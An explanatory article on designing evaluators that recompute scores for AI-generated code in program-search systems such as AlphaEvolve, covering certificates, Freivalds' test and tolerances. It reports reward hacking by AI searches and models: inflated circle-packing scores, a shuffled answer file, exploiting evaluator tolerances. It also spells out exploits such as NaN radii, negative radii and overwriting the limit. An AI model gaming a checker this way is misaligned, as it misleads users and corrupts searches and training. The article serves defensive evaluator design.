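# Evaluators for AI-generated code: recomputing reported scores so that results cannot be faked

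## What an evaluator does and how a score can be false

An evaluator is a program that runs other programs and gives each one a score. Teachers and contest organisers have long used evaluators to mark code that people wrote. Evaluators now also score code written by language models, the AI systems that generate text and code. A program that an AI system writes and submits for scoring is called a candidate program. A model can write thousands of candidates in search of one good one, far more than anybody will read, so the evaluator's scores determine which ones are kept.

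A score is trustworthy only if the evaluator computed it from the candidate's result. Candidates often report a score for themselves along with their result, and an evaluator that copies this score hasn't measured anything. The evaluator can avoid this by ignoring the reported score and computing its own from the result. This prevents one kind of false score, but other kinds take more work to prevent.

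### The propose, run and score loop

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), is a good example of how such a search runs. The user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program (which may be very crude) and an evaluation function. This function is usually Python code that takes a solution and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better. Comments in the starting program mark the blocks of code that the system may change.

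The system then draws a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration, and builds a prompt from their code and scores. A language model replies with edits to the parent. The system applies the edits to produce a child program, runs the child through the evaluator, and stores it in the database with its score. It then repeats these steps. Each draw favours programs with better scores, so later programs tend to descend from them. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), who ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, compare this process to natural selection in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*.

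For mathematical problems, the evaluation function can be very short. Suppose a mathematician wants the largest possible graph (a network of points and links) with some property. The function runs the candidate, which supplies only a graph, then checks that the graph has the property, computes its size, and returns that size as the score.

AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, used the same loop on a smaller scale. It rewrote a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from its language model, while AlphaEvolve rewrites whole files and can work with thousands. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) reports that FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions with no three in a line, larger than any such set then known. Several open-source systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve,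 now use the same loop.

Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026, according to an update to the announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). The service includes the language models, the program database and the code that assembles prompts. Customers must design and build the evaluator themselves, according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*. The quality of the search therefore now depends on code that each user writes for one problem.

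### Why one false score does lasting damage

A false score does more damage in the loop than in an ordinary test, where it misplaces one entry in a ranking, because the loop also uses scores to decide what the language model works on next. A program with an inflated score goes to the top of the database, becomes a parent, and appears in prompts as an example of success. Its children inherit both the flaw and the inflated score. If that score is better than any real solution could achieve, sound programs can't outrank them.

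Many of these systems also have rules for spreading successful programs. FunSearch keeps several separate populations of programs, called islands. It periodically discards the programs on the worse half of the islands and restarts each of those islands with a copy of a top program from one it kept. This is meant to spread good ideas, but it would also copy a program whose top score was false.

In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) kept at most five programs on each island and, 70% of the time, drew the parent of a new candidate from the top fifth by score. The top fifth of five programs is one program, so a program whose false score put it first would be the parent of about 70% of new candidates on its island until another program scored higher.

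Ishibashi and colleagues tested their system on placing 26 circles in a square of side 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of the radii is as large as possible. The best results are near 2.636. When the stronger of their two models ran with no check for cheating, the system recorded scores above ten billion. They warn that one such program can make the rest of a search "effectively meaningless", but after they discarded every score above 3, the unchecked runs still included real packings that scored 2.63599, level with the best checked run. They made only two runs per setting, so this comparison is weak. The filter also worked only because they already knew roughly what a real score looks like, whereas on an open problem a false score slightly above the record would look like a discovery.

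*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one long search for ways to shrink a language model's working memory. A program that skipped the shrinking took first place from a genuine discovery, which the search then failed to keep.

Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments and describes it as a frequent failure. Reward hacking need not be intentional. A language model may accidentally drop a few characters from a line of code, and if the result scores well, the loop keeps it.

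The same problem occurs wherever a program scores the work of an AI system. In a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks for comparing such systems, a false score misleads anyone who reads the ranking. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) found that 16% of 1,968 agent tasks were vulnerable to this problem.

A false score does more harm in reinforcement learning than in a program search, where it spoils a database that the user can delete. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, an evaluator turns each attempt into a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that well-rewarded attempts become more likely. A false score therefore changes the model itself. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) reports that early versions of its model for machine-learning engineering shuffled the sample answer file that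 came with a task and submitted it. The reward from such runs soon stopped rising, at a very low level. Even a low-scoring shortcut does harm if it scores better than the model's failed attempts at the real task.

### A small task and the terms it needs

In an invented example, the evaluator gives the candidate a list of whole numbers and a limit. The candidate must choose some of the numbers, using each at most once, so that their total comes as close to the limit as possible without exceeding it. It returns a list of the chosen numbers and reports their total.

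Given the numbers 12, 9, 7, 5 and 4 and a limit of 20, a simple candidate might always pick the largest number that still fits. It picks 12, skips 9 because that would make 21, picks 7, and stops. It returns the list 12, 7 and reports a total of 19. The best answer is 9, 7, 4, which makes 20.

The raw output is the object that the task asked for, without any claim about its quality. Here it is the list 12, 7, but in other tasks it could be a set of coordinates, a schedule, a matrix or the weights of a trained model. The reported score is the score for that output produced by the candidate or by any code the candidate can change. Here it is the 19 that came with the list. The recomputed score is the one that the evaluator calculates from the raw output with its own code. Here the evaluator adds 12 and 7 and also gets 19, so the two scores agree.

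Some claims take a lot of computation to check from scratch. Suppose the question were whether any selection from the list adds up to exactly 20, and a candidate answered only "yes". To confirm this, the evaluator might have to try all 32 possible selections, and with 50 numbers there would be more than a quadrillion. If the candidate also outputs the selection 9, 7, 4, the evaluator can confirm the answer with one short addition. A certificate is extra output, like this selection, that lets the evaluator confirm a claim with less computation than solving the problem again.

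Rounding errors can also make an evaluator reject a valid solution, which is called a false rejection. Suppose the numbers are 0.1 and 0.2 and the limit on their total is 0.3. Most computers store these fractions with tiny rounding errors, and in the usual arithmetic the total comes out slightly above 0.3, so a strict evaluator would reject the solution. To avoid this, evaluators usually set a tolerance, the amount by which an output may violate a constraint before the evaluator rejects it. A tolerance of one billionth would be enough here.

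Held-out inputs are test inputs that neither the candidate nor the system writing it has seen. In the invented task, they would be new lists with new limits.

### Five ways a score can be false

A candidate program may misstate its score, for example by returning the numbers 12 and 5 but reporting a total of 20. An evaluator that copies the reported score records 20, while one that adds the numbers records 17. Recomputation is enough to stop this kind of false score, whether it came from a bug or from a search that had learned to inflate totals, provided the raw output is plain data. One mathematician in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list with its own meaning of "length". An evaluator that uses the length such a list gives for itself is again relying on a reported score, even though its code looks like a recomputation.

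Recomputation does not stop the other four kinds.

A candidate can return a stored answer, and its whole code can consist of one line that returns 9, 7, 4. The recomputed score is 20, which is correct for that list. But if the user wanted a method for choosing numbers, the program contains none and will fail on the next list. Whether the score is false depends on the task. In much of the mathematical work with AlphaEvolve, the user wants the object itself, such as a larger graph, and how the program found it doesn't matter. Georgiev and colleagues even start each new search program from the best construction found so far. If the user wants a method, the evaluator has to vary the inputs and hide the correct answers from the candidate.

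Varied inputs are not enough if the candidate recognises them. If the evaluator always uses the same ten lists, a candidate could store ten good answers, use a poor general method for everything else, and still get an excellent average. Only held-out inputs would expose it. A weaker form of this fault can arise without stored answers, because a search that tests hundreds of candidates on the same inputs will tend to keep those whose settings happen to suit those inputs. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) took programs that four search systems had improved on the public tests of programming contests and rescored them on the contests' private tests. Two of the systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they were scored on, meaning that their gains did not carry over to the private tests. On one problem, a program whose public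 score had risen lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests.

A candidate can also alter the scoring code or its data. If the limit of 20 is stored in memory that the candidate can write to, the candidate can raise it to 1,000 and return all five numbers. The evaluator then correctly computes their sum as 37, but accepts it because it is below the altered limit. AlphaEvolve cannot edit its evaluation function, and any such system needs that rule. But the rule only restricts what the search may rewrite, and a candidate running in the same process as the evaluator may still access the evaluator's data. The evaluator must therefore run separately from the candidate, or at least set every critical value itself just before scoring. The test environment in *Progress over Points* (2025), built for programs that train language models, does the latter by inserting its own data selection and its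 own formula for measuring errors, whatever the candidate's code contains.

The last kind of false score involves no tampering and can go undetected even when the evaluator uses fresh inputs. The output passes the checks but doesn't solve the task. Suppose the evaluator checks that every returned number appears in the given list and that the total stays within the limit, but its author forgot the rule that each number may appear only once. A candidate that returns 5, 5, 5, 5 then passes every check with a total of 20, even though its answer is invalid. Real cases are often harder to spot. Georgiev and colleagues mention evaluators that have to confirm that a condition holds everywhere, for instance that a function is never negative, but test it only at selected points. A search can then find a function that dips below zero between those points.

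The remedy here is a better check, but someone must first notice that one is missing. Restricting what the language model can edit also helps. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), which applies these searches to computer systems, reports that reward hacking was more frequent and subtler when the model could rewrite a whole file than when it could make only limited edits. However, such restrictions protect only the parts of the program that the model can't edit. If the missing rule concerns the answer itself, as with the repeated fives, a candidate can break it without changing anything else.

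## Computing the score from the raw output

To rule out misstated scores, the candidate should return an object, and the evaluator should compute the score from that object with its own code. The person setting up the search defines a contract between the two programs, which specifies what the candidate's main function must return and what the evaluator does with each part of it. Contracts differ mainly in whether the evaluator copies the reported score, compares it with its own figure, or ignores it.

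### Copying, comparing or ignoring the reported score

An evaluator may check everything else and still copy the reported score. *Evaluation Agent 设计方案*, a third-party draft by JustinTX, describes such an evaluator for packing circles with ShinkaEvolve, though it is not part of the official system. In the design's simplest mode, the code passes the circles' centres and radii to a validation step, then records as the main score whatever number the program returned. If the validation step checks only the geometry, a packing can pass every check while its recorded score is several times too large.

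An evaluator can check the reported score by adding up the radii itself and rejecting any output whose reported sum differs from its own by more than a tiny amount. This stops inflated totals, but it can also reject valid packings. For example, a candidate might add up its radii, then shrink two circles to remove an overlap, and return the old total. The evaluator would reject the output even though the packing is valid and it has already computed the true score. Also, if the evaluator records the reported sum after the comparison passes, any fault in the comparison has the same effect as copying that sum without checking it.

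Ignoring the reported score is simpler than either. The investment firm Paradigm runs a contest to fit 15 semicircles of radius 1 into the smallest possible circle. Entrants send three numbers for each semicircle, two for its position and one for its angle, and the contest's software computes the radius of the smallest circle that encloses them all. The entry has no field for a score, so nobody can misstate one. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, part of the user guide for AlphaEvolve, likewise tells customers to compute the score in the evaluator, never to leave it to the language model, and to make the computation deterministic so that the same candidate always gets the same score.

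For most tasks, the evaluator should ignore the reported score when scoring but can still log it. A mismatch between the reported and recomputed scores often points to a bug in the candidate, and a run of inflated scores can be a sign that the search is moving towards programs that misreport.

### An evaluator for 26 circles in a square

Ishibashi and colleagues used the task of packing 26 circles into a square of side 1, and a solution can be checked in a few lines of code. OpenEvolve's starting program for this task, *initial_program.py*, has a main function that puts one circle in the middle and two rings of circles around it, works out how large each can be, and returns the centres, the radii and the sum of the radii. The line that computes the sum is inside the block that the language model may rewrite, so the sum is a reported score. The starting program computes it correctly, but later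 versions may not.

In JustinTX's *circle.py*, an unofficial backup copy of a ShinkaEvolve test file, the rewritable function returns only centres and radii, and a fixed function below it now computes the sum. Edits to the rewritable block can no longer change the formula. However, the fixed function still runs in the same process as the candidate's code, so an evaluator in a separate process should recompute the sum.

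The evaluator's own check could look like this, where "require" means that the evaluator rejects the output unless the condition is true:

```
score(output):
    copy the output into plain arrays: centres, radii
    require centres has 26 rows and 2 columns
    require radii has 26 entries
    require every number in centres and radii is finite
    require every radius >= 0

    for each circle with centre (x, y) and radius r:
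        require x - r >= 0 and x + r <= 1
        require y - r >= 0 and y + r <= 1

    for each pair of circles i and j:
        require distance(centre i, centre j) >= radius i + radius j

    return the sum of the 26 radii
```

A working version would loosen the border and distance conditions by a small tolerance. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) used OpenEvolve's checking script for its main run, and that script allows a tolerance of one millionth. With 26 circles there are only 325 pairs to compare, so the check takes very little compute.

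Without the shape conditions, a search could easily inflate its score. A candidate could return 100 equal circles in a 10-by-10 grid, each with radius 0.05. They fit in the square without overlapping, and their radii add up to 5, nearly twice the best result for 26 circles. Or it could return 26 centres and 27 radii. A loop over the centres would not check the last radius, but the sum would include it.

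The copying step handles outputs that aren't plain data, such as the list with its own definition of "length" that AlphaEvolve created for one mathematician. The evaluator should check and sum the same plain copy, so that no value can change between the check and the sum.

The sign condition deliberately allows a radius of zero, because requiring positive radii would reject OpenEvolve's starting program. That program puts two circles at the same point near a corner, and its sizing rule then shrinks both radii to zero. The other 24 radii add up to about 0.96. Allowing zero radii does no harm because they add nothing to the score.

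### Missing values and negative radii

The finiteness condition is the easiest to leave out, because the failure it prevents doesn't arise with ordinary numbers. When a calculation has no defined result, such as zero divided by zero, most numerical software returns a special value called NaN ("not a number") and carries on. A candidate can produce NaN by accident, for instance if its optimiser takes the square root of a negative number. Any test of whether NaN is less than, greater than or equal to something returns false.

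Many programmers would reverse the pseudocode's overlap check and reject the output if the distance between two centres is less than the sum of their radii. The two versions agree for ordinary numbers, but the reversed one misses NaN values because every less-than or greater-than comparison with NaN is false. Suppose a candidate returns 26 ordinary centres, 26 NaN radii and a reported sum of 2.9. If the evaluator also rejects radii below zero and circles that extend past the border, those conditions are false too, so the output passes every geometric check even though it contains no circles.

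Comparing the sums doesn't catch the problem either. The evaluator adds up the radii and gets NaN, and subtracting the reported 2.9 still gives NaN. Checking whether that difference exceeds the permitted error also returns false, so the evaluator finds no mismatch. If it then records the reported score, a packing that doesn't exist enters the database at 2.9, ahead of every real one.

An evaluator that ignores the reported score would record NaN instead. This is less harmful, but it can still distort the ranking. Python's `max` function keeps the first entry in a list until it finds a greater one. If NaN comes first, no later entry counts as greater, so `max` returns NaN.

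OpenEvolve's developers later changed this example's evaluator to check for NaN values and negative radii. A more general protection is to accept only what the evaluator has shown to be valid. With this rule, the overlap check becomes "accept the pair only if the distance is at least the sum of the radii", and NaN fails it because that comparison is also false. Each "require" in the pseudocode has this form. The separate finiteness condition then mainly gives a clearer error message, but it adds almost no overhead and protects the evaluator if someone later reverses a comparison.

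The same rule covers failures outside the arithmetic, such as when a candidate crashes, runs out of time, or returns text that the evaluator can't read. If the evaluator's code starts with the verdict "rejected" and changes it only after every condition has been met, it rejects the candidate in all these cases and in any others that its author didn't anticipate.

Allowing negative radii, however, can't raise the best possible score. If an output contains negative radii and passes the other checks, replacing each negative circle with a circle of radius zero in a corner of the square gives a valid packing with a larger sum of radii. The new packing is valid because no circle inside the square can cover a corner.

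The same omission is serious with a different objective. Suppose the task is to maximise the sum of the squared radii, which is proportional to the area that the circles cover. A radius of −10 adds 100 to this sum. It passes the border conditions, because x − (−10) is above 0 and x + (−10) is below 1 for any centre in the square. It also passes the overlap condition, because adding −10 to any real circle's radius gives a negative number, and distances are never negative. For real circles, the sum can't exceed about 0.32, because their combined area is π times the sum and the square has an area of 1. Conditions that seemed unnecessary for one objective therefore need to be reconsidered when the checks are reused for another.

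### Scores for rejected outputs

A rejected output often still needs a score, because the search has to rank it. Google Cloud's guide gives conflicting advice on how to set that score. The page on the optimization target makes correctness a strict requirement, so a wrong candidate gets a failure score however fast or efficient it is. Google Cloud calls this the main defence against gaming. *Evaluator implementation patterns* suggests failure scores such as −10,000, but also recommends partial credit. A program that passes four tests out of five would get 0.8, and an output that narrowly breaks a constraint would lose less than one that breaks it badly.

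Partial credit is useful early in a search, when no candidate is valid yet, because it helps guide the language model toward the ones that are closer. But it may also let an invalid output outrank a valid one. Suppose an evaluator for circle packing subtracts the size of the worst overlap from the sum of the radii. A candidate could then stack 26 circles of radius 0.5 at the center of the square. The radii add up to 13 and the worst overlap is 1, so the score is 12.

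An evaluator can meet both aims by scoring every invalid output below every valid one. A valid packing can't score less than zero, so the evaluator could give invalid packings scores between −2 and −1, with near misses close to −1 so that the search still has a gradient to follow.

A fixed failure score needs the same care. Google Cloud's guide suggests scoring speed as the negative of the running time in milliseconds. A correct program that takes 12 seconds then scores −12,000, lower than a program that crashed and received −10,000.

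### Certificates for scores that are costly to compute

Adding up 26 radii is almost instant, but some scores are very slow to compute. One example is the maximum cut of a graph, which means dividing the graph's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. All known exact methods take time that grows exponentially with the number of points in the worst case. Scoring can't take long during a search, and Google Cloud advises keeping an evaluation to roughly ten minutes.

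If the candidate supplies a certificate, the evaluator can often avoid the slowest part of the computation. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes the general method. A conventional program takes an input x and returns an output y, and the user usually can't tell whether a bug has made y wrong. A certifying algorithm also returns a certificate w. A separate program, the checker, takes x, y and w and accepts y only if w proves that it is correct for x.

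One of their examples is whether every point of a graph can be coloured red or green so that each link joins a red point to a green one. If the answer is yes, the colouring is the certificate, and the checker only has to look at each link once. If the answer is no, the certificate is a closed loop with an odd number of links, because two colours can't alternate all the way around such a loop. The checker confirms that the links exist, form a loop and are odd in number. The checker's author doesn't need to know the theorem that every graph without such a colouring contains an odd loop.

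Certificates suit AI-generated code well because only the checker has to be right, and it is usually short, however long and obscure the candidate is. Mehlhorn and his colleague Näher adopted the approach for LEDA, a library of algorithms, after they found a bug in its test for whether a graph can be drawn flat without its links crossing. According to Neumann, Schmidt and Rizkallah in *How to Trust the Output of Your Program*, this bug came to light only after years of intensive use. McConnell and colleagues count more than 100 certifying algorithms, including ones for most problems in an introductory course. One drawback is that the checker rejects a correct answer if its certificate is faulty.

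The certificate must also cover every condition of the task. An evaluator can easily confirm that a sorting program's output is in order, but a program that always returns 1, 2, 3 would pass that check. McConnell and colleagues point out that it is harder to confirm that the output contains the same elements as the input, and that the most efficient way to do so is to sort both. A candidate could make this easier by stating where in the input each element of its output came from. The evaluator would then confirm that every input position appears exactly once and that the elements match.

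Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, used a certificate in an AlphaEvolve search for Ramanujan graphs with very large cuts. Ramanujan graphs are regular graphs that closely resemble random ones by a standard mathematical measure. Each candidate had to return a cut along with its graph, as the certificate, so that the evaluator did not have to find the maximum cut itself. The evaluator checked that the graph was Ramanujan, which is quick, and returned the share of links that crossed the cut as the score. Graphs that were not Ramanujan scored minus infinity.

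Earlier computer-assisted work on this problem produced graphs of up to 12 points. Using certificates, Nagda and colleagues found graphs of up to 163 points. For graphs in which each point has four links, they raised the best known share from 7/8 (0.875) to 113/124 (about 0.911).

A score of this kind can be too low but never too high. If the candidate finds a good graph but supplies a poor cut, the graph gets less credit than it deserves, and the search may miss it. The search can't record a false discovery, because any cut the evaluator can count is at most as large as the graph's maximum cut.

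### Freivalds' test of a matrix product

For some tasks the evaluator needs no certificate, because a quick random test will catch nearly every wrong answer. An older, related test is casting out nines, which McConnell and colleagues trace back to al-Khwarizmi's book on algebra. It checks a multiplication by replacing each number with the sum of its digits, repeating until one digit is left. For 12 × 13 = 156, the digits are 3, 4 and 3. The answer passes because 3 × 4 = 12, whose digits add up to 3, matching the digit for 156.

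The test would catch a wrong answer of 166 but miss 165. Swapping two digits changes a number by a multiple of nine, which this test can't detect. Anyone who knows that the test uses nine can produce any number of wrong answers that pass. McConnell and colleagues show that the weakness disappears if the checker instead uses remainders after division by a prime picked at random from a large enough range, because most of those primes will expose any given wrong answer.

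In 1977 the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds applied the same idea to matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Suppose the task is to multiply two matrices A and B quickly, and the candidate returns a matrix C. Computing the product again by the usual method takes n³ multiplications for matrices with n rows and n columns, so the check would cost as much as the task. Freivalds' test instead works as follows:

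1. Draw a random vector x, a column of n entries that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Multiply B by x, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by x.
4. Reject C if the two results differ. Otherwise repeat with a new vector.

An error can escape one round of the check and be caught in the next. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B have rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). Their product has rows (4, 4) and (10, 8). Suppose the candidate returns (4, 4) and (10, 9), so the last entry is wrong. With x = (1, 0), multiplying x by B and then by A gives (4, 10), and so does multiplying x by the candidate's matrix, so the matrix passes. With x = (0, 1), the results are (4, 8) and (4, 9), and the evaluator rejects the matrix.

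A wrong matrix passes a single round with a probability of at most one half. If C is wrong, the difference between the true product and C has at least one nonzero entry. C passes only if this difference multiplied by x gives zero in every row, including the row with that entry. If all the other entries of x are held fixed, the entry of x that multiplies the nonzero entry can still be 0 or 1. The two values give different results for the row, so at most one of them can give zero. With exact arithmetic, the test never rejects a correct product.

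Each round multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes 3n² multiplications of numbers. For n = 1,000 that is 3 million, so 20 rounds take 60 million, compared with a billion for the full product. The probability that a particular wrong matrix passes all 20 rounds is at most 1 in 2²⁰, which is slightly less than one in a million. A long search may need more rounds, because if it submitted a million different wrong matrices, about one might pass. Using 40 rounds doubles the number of multiplications and reduces the risk for each matrix to less than one in a trillion.

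These figures hold only if the evaluator draws the vectors after the candidate has fixed its output. In the small case above, an evaluator that always used x = (1, 0) would accept the wrong matrix every time. Twenty known vectors are hardly better for n = 1,000, because each row of the error matrix has 1,000 entries and must satisfy only 20 equations. If every evaluation uses the same vectors, the search will keep any program whose errors they fail to detect, even if the program wasn't built to exploit them.

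Google Cloud advises that the same candidate should always get the same score. A correct product satisfies this because it passes whatever the random vectors are. To make the verdict on wrong products repeatable too, the evaluator can compute the vectors from the candidate's output combined with a secret number. The same output then always gets the same vectors, but the candidate can't predict them.

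### Using AI to speed up the checker

Sometimes an evaluator has no convenient certificate or random test to use and must do the slow calculation. Nagda and colleagues had this problem in another part of their work, where they wanted to prove that the best division of a graph's points into four groups is hard even to approximate. Proofs of this type use a gadget, a small graph that translates one piece of a problem already known to be hard into a piece of the new problem. A better gadget gives a stronger theorem. To score a gadget, an evaluator has to consider every way of dividing its points among the groups. The final gadget has 19 points, which can be divided in 4¹⁹ ways, or about 275 billion.

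They therefore gave AlphaEvolve a second task: making the evaluator faster. The candidate programs were now evaluators themselves. Each one's score was the size of the largest graphs it could handle in an average of one second, on a test set drawn from 20 random models.

The obvious way to get a high score on such a task is to skip part of the calculation, and Nagda and colleagues describe preventing this as their biggest challenge. They required each fast evaluator to give the right answers on the test set, and had a separate language model read the code and judge whether it was correct. Either check alone let incorrect evaluators through, but the researchers inspected the results themselves and found that the two together were enough. For large graphs, the original program was too slow to supply the right answers, so the researchers took them from earlier fast evaluators that had passed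 both checks. An error missed in one of those evaluators could therefore have become the standard for later versions.

For gadgets of 19 points, the final version of the evaluator ran 10,000 times faster than the brute-force program, which tries every possibility. It took about a second per gadget, which implies nearly three hours for brute force. That is far too long for each candidate in a search but acceptable for one finished result, so Nagda and colleagues used the fast evaluator during the search and checked the final gadgets again with the brute-force program. They used the gadget for four groups to prove that no efficient method can guarantee a result within a factor of 0.987 of the best, unless P = NP. The previous figure was 0.9883.

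According to *AI as a research partner* (Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan, 2025), the theorem depends on the proof framework that surrounds the gadget and on the verification of the gadget itself, so it doesn't depend on any checking code that AlphaEvolve wrote. The second check covers only the gadgets that survived the search. If the fast evaluator had scored an even better gadget too low, the search would have dropped it and nobody would have known. For a mathematical record, this is the better error to risk, since a missed discovery is less harmful than a false one.

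For circle packing, Lange and colleagues similarly searched with OpenEvolve's more lenient script, then tested the result with AlphaEvolve's exact checking code.

### What a checked example can prove

Even when the evaluator checks an object correctly, the object may prove less than the user wants. The research organisation Epoch AI has had to work out this difference for many problems in *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, its collection of mathematical problems that were unsolved when it chose them. For each problem, mathematicians have written a program, which Epoch calls a verifier, that can check a proposed solution, although nobody had a solution to test it on. The collection had grown to 50 problems by the end of July 2026.

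The most straightforward problems ask for an object that may not exist. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which multiplying any two different rows entry by entry and adding the products gives zero. Mathematicians have long conjectured that such matrices exist for every size divisible by four, and 668 was the smallest such size with no known example. In August 2026 Epoch marked this problem as solved by AI, after a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution by three people and the company's model Claude. Checking a matrix of this size takes about 223,000 row comparisons in whole-number arithmetic, with no rounding. A valid matrix settles the question for 668 but leaves the conjecture open for other sizes.

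For other problems, the goal is to prove a bound. The rank of an elliptic curve, for instance, is the number of independent points with rational coordinates that the curve has. A list of 30 such points would prove that the curve's rank is at least 30, but not that it is exactly 30, because there might be more independent points that nobody has found.

A single counterexample can also refute a general claim, but it has to be small enough for the verifier to handle. In 2026 Epoch removed a problem about stretched Littlewood–Richardson coefficients because it was no longer confident that a small enough counterexample existed. It removed two others, one on surfaces with many singular points and one on untying knots, because their verifiers would not have identified correct solutions reliably enough. The knot problem asked for an algorithm that gives the right answer for every knot. A program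 can test such an algorithm on many knots, but correct answers on those knots don't prove that it works on all knots.

Proving that an object is the best possible is usually harder still. A valid packing of 26 circles with a sum of 2.6359 proves that the maximum is at least 2.6359. Proving that 2.6359 is the maximum would require showing that no other arrangement has a larger sum, and a list of centres and radii doesn't show that. Packomania's *The best known packings of variable-sized circles in a square*, which covers up to 100 circles, therefore prints the sum in bold only where the packing has been proven optimal.

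A separate calculation can put an upper bound on any further improvement. For a given number of circles and a given total area, the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal. If 26 equal circles could fill the whole square, each would have a radius of about 0.1106, so no packing can have a sum above about 2.877. Paradigm gives its contestants a similar limit, which is that by area alone, the circle around the 15 semicircles must have a radius of at least about 2.74.

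Limits of this kind can also reveal faults in the evaluator. If a circle packing scores clearly above 2.877, the user can tell that one of the checks is faulty without knowing the current record. This test can't detect a false score between 2.636 and 2.877, though.

For some problems, a candidate can supply a limit on the best possible score. Suppose each link in a network has a capacity, and the task is to find the set of links with the smallest total capacity whose removal stops anything from traveling from one given point to another. McConnell and colleagues explain that a flow, a plan for sending as much as possible between the two points, can serve as the certificate. All of the flow must pass through the removed links, so no flow can exceed the total capacity of any such set. If the candidate returns a set with a total capacity of 10 and a flow of 10, the evaluator can confirm both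 totals by addition, and together they prove that no such set has a smaller capacity.

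## Tolerances, rounding and exact checks

The circle-packing evaluator accepts two circles only if the distance between their centres is at least the sum of their radii. Because of rounding errors, this rule rejects some valid packings. For example, suppose a circle of radius 0.2 is centred at (0.2, 0.2) and a circle of radius 0.3 at (0.5, 0.6). The centres are 0.3 apart horizontally and 0.4 vertically, so they are exactly 0.5 apart and the circles touch. But in the usual binary floating-point format, which keeps about 16 significant digits, the computed distance is 0.49999999999999994. This is less than 0.5, the sum of the radii, so the evaluator rejects the packing.

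Good packings have many such contacts. Packomania lists 78 in its best packing of 26 circles, equal to the number of unknowns (two coordinates and a radius for each circle). Rounding is likely to push some of these contacts past the limit, so evaluators usually allow a tolerance.

A search will exploit that tolerance. If two programs find the same packing but one overlaps its circles by the permitted amount, that program scores slightly higher and the loop favours it. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for ways to stack blocks so that they lean as far as possible over the edge of a table. The resulting program referred to the evaluator's tolerance by name and stopped exactly two tolerances short of the tipping point. The stack was valid because that evaluator required a safety margin, but a program with access to the tolerance could just as easily use all of it.

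### What a tolerance is worth for 26 circles

If an evaluator lets each circle cross the border by up to e and each pair overlap by up to e, it will accept any valid packing with every radius enlarged by e/2. Each pair then overlaps by at most e, and each circle crosses the border by at most e/2. With 26 circles, this adds 26 × e/2, or 13e, to the sum of the radii. For a tolerance of 0.000001, that is 0.000013.

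A search can gain a little more by also moving the circles outward, because this trick uses only half of the tolerance at the border. Subtracting e/2 from every radius in an accepted packing shows how much more is possible. After the subtraction, no circles overlap and none crosses the border by more than e/2, so they form a valid packing of a square of side 1 + e. The sum of their radii is therefore at most 1 + e times the best sum for the unit square, about 2.636. Adding back the 13e subtracted from the radii gives a total gain of at most about 15.6e.

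The way the programmer writes the condition also affects how much overlap a tolerance allows. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) states the no-overlap rule in terms of squared distances, a common form because it avoids square roots. If a tolerance of e applies to the squares, two circles of typical size (radius 0.1) can overlap by about 2.5e, compared with e if it applies to the distances themselves.

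The reported records of AlphaEvolve (2.63586) and ShinkaEvolve (2.63598) differ by about 0.00012. A tolerance of 0.000001 can explain at most about an eighth of that. To explain the whole difference, the tolerance would have to be about 0.0000092 if the search only enlarged the circles, or 0.0000077 if it also moved them. An evaluator with a tolerance of 0.00001, which looks just as harmless in the code, could not distinguish a real improvement of this size from a gain that came only from the tolerance.

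The evaluator can fix this by shrinking every radius by the tolerance, e, and then checking the packing with no tolerance. A circle that crossed the border by e now just touches it, and a pair that overlapped by e now has a gap of e. This lowers the sum of the radii by 26e, or 0.000026 for a tolerance of 0.000001. Shrinking by slightly more than e keeps rounding errors at the border from making the strict check fail. If the evaluator first measures the worst violation in the packing, it can shrink the radii by that amount instead, which is often much less than e.

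### Comparing the packing records

Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) used this repair in *ThetaEvolve*. Their system of the same name searched with OpenEvolve's tolerance of 0.000001, whereas AlphaEvolve's check was strict. The table applies the same repair to all three systems.

| System | Reported sum | Tolerance | Sum after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | 2.63586276 | none | 2.63586276 |
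| ShinkaEvolve | 2.63598325 | 0.000001 | 2.63595725 |
| ThetaEvolve | 2.63598308 | 0.000001 | 2.63595708 |

Both later records still beat AlphaEvolve's by about 0.000094, so they are real improvements. (Wang and colleagues put ShinkaEvolve's tolerance at 0.0000001, which would make its loss smaller still.)

The top two scores, from ShinkaEvolve and ThetaEvolve, differ by 0.00000017, far less than the tolerance could produce. Packomania's best packing, as of August 2026, has a sum of 2.635983084918. ThetaEvolve's figure matches this to all eight decimals, which suggests that its packing hardly uses the tolerance. The figure Lange and colleagues give for ShinkaEvolve is 0.00000017 higher than Packomania's. Overlaps of about 0.00000001 would be enough to explain that excess, so it probably comes from the tolerance and not from a better packing.

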